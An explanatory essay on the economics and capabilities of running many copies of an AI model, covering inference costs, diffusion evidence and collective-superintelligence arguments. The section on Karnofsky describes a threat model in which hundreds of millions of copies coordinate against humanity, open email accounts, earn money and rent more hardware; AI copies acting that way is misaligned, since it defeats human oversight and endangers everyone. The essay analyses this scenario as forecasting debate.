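# Running many copies of an advanced AI system: costs, deployment and what the copies can do together

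## What it means to copy a trained AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The weights determine how the model behaves. A developer produces them once, at great expense. Because the weights are a file that can be copied perfectly, anyone who has them and suitable chips can then run many copies of the model at once.

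Training is the process that produces a model's weights. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In the main phase of training, it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, while a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Later phases reward it for useful answers or correct solutions. Researchers measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP, for floating-point operations), which they call training compute. Running the trained model is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. To write an answer, the chips use the weights to predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat.

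*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost that produces a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of the weights leaves no less for others, as with a chemical formula. Inference is a recurring cost because every extra answer takes chips and electricity. In an essay on the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI models, Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips while a running model uses a few dozen, and argues that this difference leads to increasing returns to scale.

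Training and running a model are not always separate stages. Developers fine-tune models after release, put out intermediate versions while training continues, and have methods for updating the weights during use. Still, the weights usually stay fixed from one release to the next, and the discussion below assumes they do.

### What one copy is

A copy (often called an "instance") is one running session of a trained model, with its own task and context. The context is all the text the session can work from: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. Every copy of a model uses the same weights.

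*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which entity in a language model might count as a mind, distinguishes the model in the abstract, the physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and the virtual instance (the model at work in a single conversation, whatever the hardware). Here, a copy means a virtual instance. The number of machines is a poor guide to the number of copies, because one chip can process many conversations in parallel and one conversation can move between data centres, with one reply computed in New York and the next in Texas. Other sources use the terms loosely, which affects how copies are counted. Epoch AI's figure of a few dozen chips per "instance", for example, seems to refer to a loaded set of weights, which can serve a great many sessions at once.

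Two copies have identical weights, so they can differ in ability only through the text in their contexts, as *Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) states in its formal account of such systems. Their outputs can differ even when their contexts match, because the model produces a probability for each possible next token and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies that start from the same question may therefore follow different lines of reasoning.

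Each session also builds up a store of intermediate results, called the KV cache. For each token, the model computes a "key", which indexes the information at that point in the text, and a "value", which carries the information. When the model processes later tokens, it finds the relevant keys and draws on the matching values. The cache is richer than a transcript. For example, in Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than today's leading ones, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links between the prediction at the 101st token and earlier text in the same conversation.

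Copies run this way do not automatically share what they learn. If one copy spends an hour finding a bug in a software library, a second copy running on the same chips a minute later has no record of it unless a person or program writes the finding down and puts it in the second copy's context. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that work in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results), uses this method. Its test program writes an agent's identity to a private file once, then opens 32 fresh conversations, each of which loads the file at the start. Changes to the file carry over from one conversation to the next, but the dialogue does not. To build a lesson into every future copy, a developer has to train the model on it, which produces a new set of weights.

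Whoever copies an AI system can choose how much the new copy starts with. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, lists the options: duplicate the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. With the last option, a user can take a copy that has studied a problem for an hour and split it into a hundred, all of which have that hour's work in their contexts and diverge from then on. Unlike a person who joins a project late, a copy made this way needs no briefing when it is created, but it does need to be told what the other copies do afterwards.

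### Why one set of chips runs many copies

Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. Writing one token takes relatively little arithmetic, but the chips must first fetch the weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes, on a rack of 72 connected Nvidia chips. If the rack served its users one at a time, it would have to fetch weights from memory again for every token, and most of its computing power would go unused.

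The software groups requests from many sessions into a batch. For each new token, the chips read the weights once and use them for every session in the batch. Sessions cannot share a KV cache, so the rack must store and read a separate one for each. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes. This is small next to the weights, so once a rack is running one copy, running another hundred adds little expense. The cache grows with the length of the text, however, so copies that work through long documents or large programs leave room for fewer others. Even with short texts, larger batches stop helping once calculation becomes the bottleneck.

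### Three things to do with more copies

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines using the chips that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it. He writes that each copy could work on an unrelated task, or all could work together as people do. He adds that some groups might receive extra training for particular jobs. Strictly, those would no longer be copies, because their weights would differ. Working separately and working together make very different demands, and a third use fits neither category.

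Most copies today serve separate users. One person might ask for a contract summary and another for help with homework, each in their own session. A mistake in one session doesn't affect the others. The sessions also don't need to exchange information, so twice as many copies can serve twice as many people.

Copies can also make many attempts at one problem. A mathematician might run a thousand sessions on the same conjecture, hoping that random variation leads one of them to a proof. The sessions don't need to communicate either, but picking out a correct answer takes a verifier, which can be a test, a proof checker, another model or a person able to judge the answers. Without a verifier, the mathematician would have to read through the candidate proofs, of which there could be a thousand.

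Dividing one project among copies is harder. Someone must split the work into parts, give each copy what it needs to know, and combine the results. Tian and colleagues had trouble with the last step in a small test of coding agents. They gave copies of one model concurrent tasks on the same program, each in an isolated workspace. When the tasks touched overlapping code, the work passed its tests in nine cases out of ten before merging. After a plain merge into the main program, success fell to 33% on average over three runs. When the tasks touched separate code, 80% still passed after merging. A procedure that tried out each merge first and showed the copy what the other copy had changed raised success in the overlapping cases to 63%. With ten cases and a crude baseline, the test can't establish how well copies cooperate in general, but it does show that work that passes in isolation can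 fail when combined.

### The intensive and extensive margins

GATE uses two terms from economics to distinguish AI doing more of the same work from AI doing new kinds of work. The intensive margin is the amount of work AI does on tasks it can already perform, and the extensive margin is the share of all tasks it can perform.

GATE measures the intensive margin in "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is N = C / R, where C is the inference compute assigned to the task and R is the inference compute needed to match one human worker at it. Doubling the chips assigned to a task therefore doubles its digital workers. Additional digital workers don't help with tasks the model can't do, and this matters a good deal in GATE because the tasks in an economy depend on one another. If AI can draft any number of building plans but people still have to inspect the sites, the inspections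 limit how much gets built.

More training compute mainly widens the range of tasks a model can do. More inference compute runs more digital workers, and it can also widen that range by letting a model reason for longer or by combining the outputs of several copies working on the same problem. GATE models this second effect by multiplying the training compute by the m-th root of the factor by which inference compute increases, with m between 1 and 2. For example, if m is 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute on a hard task performs like one trained with 10^31 FLOP, because the square root of 100 is 10. The formula holds only over a limited range. GATE draws on earlier Epoch AI work in which most single techniques could trade inference compute for training compute over one or two orders of magnitude, and combinations of techniques rarely over more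 than a few. Beyond that range, running a model on more chips does not let it do a task that is too complex for it.

Suppose a company has ten thousand documents to translate. If one copy of an AI system can translate one document well, ten thousand copies can translate them all in about the time that one document takes, because no copy needs to see another's work. The extra copies let the company translate more at once, but they don't expand the range of things the AI can do. If the model has a poor command of the language, all ten thousand translations will be poor.

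The same ten thousand copies could instead be given a single large software project, such as a new operating system, that no copy could finish alone. The total labour may be comparable, but here one copy's decision about how to store files constrains the work of hundreds of others, and they have to learn of it. If the project divides well and the parts fit together, the group completes the task, and the extensive margin has moved with no change to the weights. Otherwise, the company has paid for thousands of parts that don't form a working system. GATE's count of digital workers is the same in either case, because dividing C by R measures how much labour is available, not whether that labour can be combined.

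Forecasters disagree about what happens when a developer can copy a trained advanced AI system at will. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* presents the view that copies mainly let one system serve more users, each of whom swaps a slightly worse program for a slightly better one, as happens with most software. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* presents the view that a very large number of copies, none more capable than a skilled person, could together do what no single copy could. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, presents the view that if the best results come to depend on heavy inference compute for each task, high running costs will keep the number of copies small at first.

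## The case that copies mainly serve more users

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, argued in about 2018 that it is misleading to picture the copying of a newly trained model as the sudden arrival of new workers. On Karnofsky's count, there would be hundreds of millions of these workers.

AI Impacts asked whether progress would jump around the time someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. It measures a jump, or "discontinuity", by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Jumps worth more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five of them. It therefore wanted a specific reason to expect one from AGI, and two of the reasons it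 considered depend on copying.

### Cheap copies and what they replace

According to the argument that AI Impacts calls "deployment scaling", the first advanced system takes an enormous amount of research, but the second takes almost none. The world could therefore go from one such system to a huge number in a short time, and the total intelligence outside human brains would jump.

"Train vs. test" reaches the same conclusion by considering hardware ("test" here means running a trained system). Developers use computation to search for a good design, to train a system built to that design, and to run the trained system. If the search takes much more computation than the training, and the training much more than the running, then anyone who has enough hardware for the search can also run vast numbers of copies of the resulting system.

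AI Impacts gives the same reply to both. Almost every product takes a lot of work up front and little work per unit after that. Software is the extreme case, since making more of it doesn't require building a factory. If easy reproduction were enough to cause discontinuities, they would be common. They are rare, and AI Impacts thinks this is because most new products follow a slightly worse one that already existed in many copies.

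Its example is an audio player. Suppose a programmer writes a better one and a million people install it. There are now a million copies of the new player, but all of those computers could already play music. If the old player scored 100 on some scale of quality and the new one scores 103, each owner has gained only 3 points. With N machines, an old quality of a and a new quality of b, the total gain is N × (b − a). The gain also arrives gradually, because the old player works well enough that owners have little reason to hurry.

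In the formula, copying multiplies the gap between new and old software. A million copies of slightly better software add up to a modest improvement spread over a million machines, while copying much better software spreads a large improvement quickly. AI Impacts accepts that human-level software, had someone produced it at the time of writing, might have spread to a lot of hardware fast and caused a discontinuity. But software that far ahead of everything else would already have been a discontinuity before anyone copied it, so on this view copying can amplify an existing jump, and it is hard to see how it could create one.

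AI Impacts thinks the deployment scaling argument rests on a confusion. It is less confident in its reply to the train vs. test argument, and allows that it may have missed a stronger version that other people find compelling.

The reply is stronger now than it was in 2018. No general-purpose AI assistant was in wide use then, so the claim that AGI would replace "somewhat worse software" was a forecast about software that did not yet exist. Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such assistants for very large numbers of people. When one of these companies releases a new model, it mostly moves existing users over from the old one, much as in the audio-player story.

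### Adoption as the limit

AI Impacts mentions gradual adoption only briefly, but it is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor, and individuals begin to use them. The last and usually slowest step is for organisations to change how they work and governments to adapt their laws.

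Copying lets a company make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment, and they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use the ability, for how long and for what.

Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. More copies would not have helped. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. This supports the claim that supply does not bring adoption by itself. It also shows that adoption isn't always slow, since OpenAI removed this barrier by changing its product and users had nothing to learn.

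Other barriers are harder to remove. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for Second Thoughts, which the pair checked in draft, repeats their example of a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Copying such a tool to a thousand more hospitals would spread its errors, and finding them takes a trial in a real ward. Air traffic control, another of the pair's examples, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the harm from the delay.

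In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes adoption as happening "at human speed". He cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Newman suggests two replies that someone who expects faster change might make. Earlier technologies forced people to rearrange their work around the machine, whereas a capable enough AI could adapt to the job as it stands. And if some firms adopt it quickly, they may drive slower ones out of business. Both replies depend on how good each copy is, not on how many there are, and AI Impacts also emphasizes the quality of each copy.

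### What the usage figures show

OpenAI said at a briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the company's earlier disclosures, including 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 400 million in February 2025 and more than 800 million that October. OpenAI changed its models many times over those three years and the count rose throughout, roughly as one would expect if each release went mainly to people who already had a slightly worse model. But growth was slower than OpenAI had aimed for. In July 2026, a headline in The Information described ChatGPT as approaching a billion weekly users seven months after the company's target date.

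A count of people is a weak test, though, because someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe counts as a weekly user, just like someone who uses it all day. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users and 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. By the time the user count had passed 900 million, OpenAI put the API figure at more than 15 billion, so users had increased by about an eighth while API traffic had grown to two and a half times its earlier level. The API serves software developers and not ChatGPT's own users, so the two figures do not give tokens per person, but they show that demand for a model's output can grow far faster than its number of users.

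A single person can now keep several copies busy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the use of Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents in parallel. For each of these users, that is equivalent to at least two and a half copies working around the clock. Extra copies can therefore do more work for the same user as well as serve more users. The audio-player argument still applies if the previous model could do that kind of work.

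Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses, out of a panel of 1.2 million, and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to a chart of the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Both figures come from a question introduced in November 2025, which covers AI use in any business function. Earlier surveys asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, according to the software developer Simon Willison, whose *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) also breaks the results down by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, an average of 40.7% used AI over the six surveys to October 2026.

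Other surveys find much wider use of AI, but most of that use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

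These results fit the diffusion argument, since firms that could have opened thousands of sessions opened few, but they do not prove it. An executive may see no effect on productivity because the firm has been slow to change, or because the models it tried were not good enough at the tasks that mattered. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues covers three years, and for much of that time models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Separating the two explanations would require following firms that had the same model and the same tasks but different obstacles to using it.

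### Whose abilities grew?

In *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's economists Chin and Richmond (2026) found that a good deal of ChatGPT use at work was for tasks outside the user's own occupation. If copies only served more people doing the same things, one might instead expect an accountant to use AI for accounting and a designer to use it for design. The economists analysed a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users whose business accounts showed their occupations. These users worked in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing or sales.

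A model matched each message, using up to nine earlier messages for context, to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. A message counted as generic if most of the eight groups share its activity, as with writing emails. It counted as within the occupation if its activity belongs to the user's own occupation or closely resembles one that does. The rest counted as cross-occupation.

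| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Share without generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% | – |
| Within the user's occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Cross-occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

Of the messages about work specific to one occupation, more than two in five came from people in a different occupation. The share was 77% for people in customer experience and 75% for designers. Common requests included promotional material, financial calculations and help with computer faults. Among people who sent a typical number of messages, cross-occupation messages made up 18.9% of the total in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in workspaces of more than a hundred. Perhaps people in the small workspaces had no specialist colleague to ask. But Chin and Richmond point out that workspace size may reflect many other differences, and heavy users showed no steady trend.

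The 43.5% is not evidence that AI can do a wider range of work than before. A marketer who asks ChatGPT to fix a script is using an ability that the model already had, and a programmer could have asked the same model for the same thing. In GATE's terms, the AI's extensive margin hasn't changed, although the marketer's may have widened to include new tasks.

Even the claim about workers should be read with caution, because Chin and Richmond did not observe whether the answers were good, whether anyone used them or whether a specialist checked them. They could not tell whether the user could have done the task without AI, so a designer who had always written her own advertising copy would look the same in the data as one who had never tried. OpenAI also sells the product under study. The finding still fits the view that copies mainly serve more users, because it describes AI giving people an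 existing ability that they previously had to ask a colleague for.

More than a quarter of the Codex work done by OpenAI's business staff was engineering or coding, which again looks like users taking on work from another occupation. But Codex itself had also changed. OpenAI attributes the longer and more varied tasks that people gave it to stronger models and new product features. The AI's own range therefore grew through training and engineering, not because more copies were running.

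### When there is no slightly worse predecessor

The audio-player argument applies only if an old product was almost as good as the new one, and for some tasks there may be no such product. Suppose a job consists of 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in about 0.6% of attempts (0.95^100), if its mistakes are independent. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. An improvement of about five percentage points per step therefore turns a useless model into a fairly dependable one. Nobody was running the old model on this job, so the new copies do not displace older ones, and the developer can start as many as its chips allow.

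AI Impacts discusses thresholds of this kind, using the example of a boat that improves steadily until one day it can reach the next island. One of its replies is that people can see a valuable threshold coming and will spend heavily to cross it. If a gun that fired slightly faster were worth a hundred times more, manufacturers would make it even at nearly a hundred times the cost. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, with no jump in value for money. AI Impacts admits that this is theory and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it. The reply also fits AI poorly, because a gun manufacturer pays the higher cost for every gun, while an AI developer can pay to cross a threshold once, in training, and then copy the result cheaply. The comparison with guns holds only if each run is also expensive, as in Ord's scenario.

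AI Impacts has a better reply, which is that jobs differ in length and in how much a mistake matters, so each needs a different level of reliability. The model that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step jobs but finishes a ten-step job 90% of the time, so people were already using it for shorter work. Self-driving cars followed this course. Second Thoughts notes that Waymo's cars carried passengers on city streets before they could handle freeways or snow. A model that isn't reliable enough to do a job alone can also be useful to someone who checks its output, and *AI as Normal Technology* points out that even unreliable AI is good at catching other people's errors. With thousands of different thresholds across the economy, AI should become useful gradually rather than all at once.

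For a single job, this does not answer the objection, because AI Impacts could say that the AI merely replaces a slightly worse or slightly better human worker. But a new audio player replaces old ones one for one, while software can be run in far greater numbers than there are people to do the work. Suppose 10,000 specialists can do a certain analysis, and a developer trains a model that does it equally well and runs a million copies. The formula N × (b − a) gives a gain of zero because the quality of the work is the same, yet the capacity to do the analysis has grown about a hundredfold. The formula assumes that old and new exist in equal numbers. When they don't, the number of copies matters even if quality stays the same.

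AI Impacts is therefore right that the jump begins with the model, since a million copies of the version that failed would have been useless. But "amplify" can mean anything from slightly better music on a million computers to a rare skill becoming abundant within weeks.

The diffusion argument is then the main reason to expect such abundance to have modest effects at first, because someone has to want a hundred times more analysis and be able to use it. That constraint is weakest when developers use their own systems. Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's tokens until August 2025 and more than 85% by June 2026, a much faster change than any in the Census figures. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve AI systems, a use of copies that needs no outside customers.

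The reply from AI Impacts also assumes that each copy works alone. If copies could check each other's work and together finish a job that each would fail alone, copying itself would create the jump.

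## The case that copies together can do what one cannot

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intelligence could far exceed today's. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any person or organisation today across many very general fields. No member has to be brilliant, so a developer with one competent model and enough chips could supply all the members by copying it.

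A collective does best on tasks with parts that different minds can work on at the same time. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, a collective improves when it gains more minds or organises them better. Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) would suit different tasks at first, but that each could eventually produce the others. A large enough group of ordinary copies might design a model better than any of them, and so gain indirect access to its abilities.

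The reading group's notes suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because a group has to split up the task and spend effort communicating. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel will find it only a little sooner than one. A group may have a wider mix of knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another. Developers can rarely choose between the two, though, because a copy writes tokens one at a time, which limits how much extra chips can speed it up, whereas extra chips can always run more copies.

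### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky quantified this idea in Cold Takes in 2022. Bostrom and others had warned about systems far more intelligent than people, but Karnofsky argued that even systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, because there would be so many of them. He imagined a single AI system, developed around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

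His figures draw on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation advanced AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training the system would take about 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

- 10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds of running time
- 10^16 seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 317 million years

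The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky wrote that this was more than a thousand times the number of people at Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The calculation gives a total running time, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the chips must have been faster and could run about 1.2 billion copies, which would use up the same total in 100 days. Comparing the number of copies with the size of a human workforce understates the work the copies could do, because they never stop, while a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 hours a year. If each copy works at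 a person's pace, 10^16 seconds is about 1.4 billion working years.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run a copy. If running a copy took a hundred times more computation and training took the same amount, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. But he also chose a fairly low training requirement, to fit an early arrival, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions for both would give an even higher number. He did not mean the single system as a literal prediction. A developer might prefer fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and he expected total productivity to be at least as high either way.

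One reader asked how the developer would pay to run the copies. If it owns the supercomputer, it has already paid for the chips, which would otherwise stand idle after training. If it rents servers, running copies costs extra, and training may already have used up the budget, or 99% of it. Karnofsky replied that his argument depends on a developer having twice the resources that training takes. He accepted that the first system might consume everything its developer had. But if investors had paid that much for a speculative project, he expected them to pay at least as much again once it worked. He also expected falling computing costs to soon let someone afford both training and running the copies.

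The reply is persuasive if each copy earns more than it costs to run, and a system that could do any remote job presumably would. Even in the reader's example, the remaining 1% would pay for about 3 million copies for a year, which is more than ten times Google's workforce by Karnofsky's comparison. The objection is more serious if a copy costs more to run than a person costs to employ, because investors would then have little reason to pay for millions of copies.

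Karnofsky treated the 300 million as a starting point. He thought the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which could quickly lead to a population of billions. In its introduction to a podcast interview with him, 80,000 Hours describes a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level systems, where those systems would do most of the thinking.

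Part of this argument works even if copies are bad at teamwork, because a hundred million copies with separate jobs could pool their wages. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a quantitative trader. But such people are well paid partly because they are rare, and a hundred million new traders could not all make a trader's income from the same markets. To gain resources on the scale he describes, the copies would have to spread across the economy or produce something new, such as a technology, and producing something new would often require them to work together.

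### A country of geniuses and a company of copies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) combines the three forms in a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In quality, its "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, an estimate based on the AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. It runs as millions of copies, a number that matches the size of the computing clusters Amodei expected by about 2027.

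He repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years. To convey the danger, Amodei asked readers to imagine advising a government on a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He did not explain how he got from millions of copies to 50 million people. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people at ordinary speed, but if he reached the figure this way, it already includes the tenfold speed, and making each of the 50 million ten times faster counts that speed twice.

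*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes copies working inside a single fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, in March 2027 OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, an expert programmer that works at 30 times human speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year's thinking in a week. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million copies, probably in part because OpenBrain has far less computing power. Early in the scenario, its new data centres can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, a hundredth of what he assumed.

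Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved somewhat later, although nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The copy counts are best read as details of one plausible story because, as Lifland pointed out, a more concrete scenario is less likely to come true in full.

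Amodei and the scenario both expect results to grow more slowly than the number of copies. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, which multiplies out to the work of 6 million programmers. Its overall progress becomes only four times faster, because research also needs computing power, which more programmers don't provide. Amodei makes a similar point by comparing intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use once it runs out of planes. He expects his country of geniuses to speed up the most important discoveries in biology by at least ten times, and to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in a single year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

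### Where a group's extra ability would come from

These authors rely on several mechanisms, and only some of them could give a group abilities that a single copy lacks.

By dividing the labour, copies could finish a project that no single copy could finish alone, such as an operating system, even if each part is a task that one copy can do. If a project would take one copy 10,000 years and can be split evenly into independent parts, 10,000 copies could finish it in about a year.

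Copies could also search in parallel for an idea that any one of them would probably miss. Amodei's main example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes hundreds of such discoveries are waiting. Many, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different copies could pursue them at the same time. Parallel search can solve problems that a single attempt almost never solves, provided each attempt has some chance of succeeding and a verifier can recognise a success.

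Amodei notes that a few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which he takes as evidence of skill rather than luck. If skill matters most, a million copies of an average biologist might achieve little, and most of the progress in his account would come from the quality of each copy. Karnofsky's argument assumes only human ability, so Amodei's example supports it less than it first appears to.

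Working faster and without breaks mostly lets copies do more of the tasks they can already do. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book, points out that brains tire after a few hours and chips don't. A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, more than four times as long as a full-time employee. At ten times human speed, it would do about 44 times as much. Speed makes a new task possible when there is a deadline, such as finding the source of a cyberattack before the attack spreads. Large groups can be poor at acting quickly. In an example from the *Superintelligence 5* notes, a shop employee who sees someone steal chewing gum can react at once, but the company as a whole can help only through rules and training it worked out months or years before.

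Copying also transfers every skill perfectly and at once, whereas children have to learn what their parents know. Once a developer has trained one good tax adviser, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, assembling a large team in minutes without years of training. This only provides more of the same skill, so any new abilities would have to come from the way the team divides its work.

The most ambitious mechanism is pooled learning. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knows everything any copy learned during the previous hour. Some of this would only save time, because the other copies would not have to solve the same problem again. But pooling could also make new tasks possible. A doctor may see a certain rare disease once in a career. If a million copies each saw a few patients and pooled their notes,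 every copy could draw on more cases of the disease than any doctor has seen.

Today's copies depend on written notes to share lessons, and the notes soon outgrow a copy's context. Suppose a billion copies each write a 100-word note every hour. A copy whose context can hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, has room for 7,500 of those billion notes. Copies could search a shared database instead, but a copy that doesn't know a lesson exists may never look for it. Training the lessons into the weights would take far longer than exchanging notes. Bostrom himself noted that minds can transfer memories directly only if they store them in a standard format. Copies of one model have an advantage here because they all process stored information with identical weights, but merging what two copies have learned is harder than moving it from one to the other.

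### Whether copies combine with little loss

Karnofsky's 300 million is a count of workers, so to conclude that they could do what no single copy could, he also has to assume that their work combines with little loss. His essay says little about how this would happen. He assumes that the systems coordinate, and adds in a footnote that they have many ways to do so, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another. When a reader asked why they would coordinate, Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope and had no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that systems developed in very similar ways would share many goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people.

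Bostrom expects low losses because a "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would not waste effort the way human groups do when their members want different things. The copies would have no reason to compete for promotion or protect their own departments, as employees may.

But conflicting aims cause only some of the waste in human groups. Tian and colleagues tested coding agents that were copies of one model and had nothing to compete for, yet most of their merged work failed when their tasks touched the same code. Identical weights can also make a group worse at catching mistakes, because a second copy will often miss what the first one missed, while a colleague with different training might notice it. If copies collaborate as people do, as Amodei expects, they may also lose a great deal of effort in the process.

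In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that these losses can cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra minds. He estimated that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed limited attention, since researchers can read only so many papers and tend to read the ones that others already cite. A thousand times more scientists might then produce a thousand times more papers without many more discoveries that anyone notices and uses.

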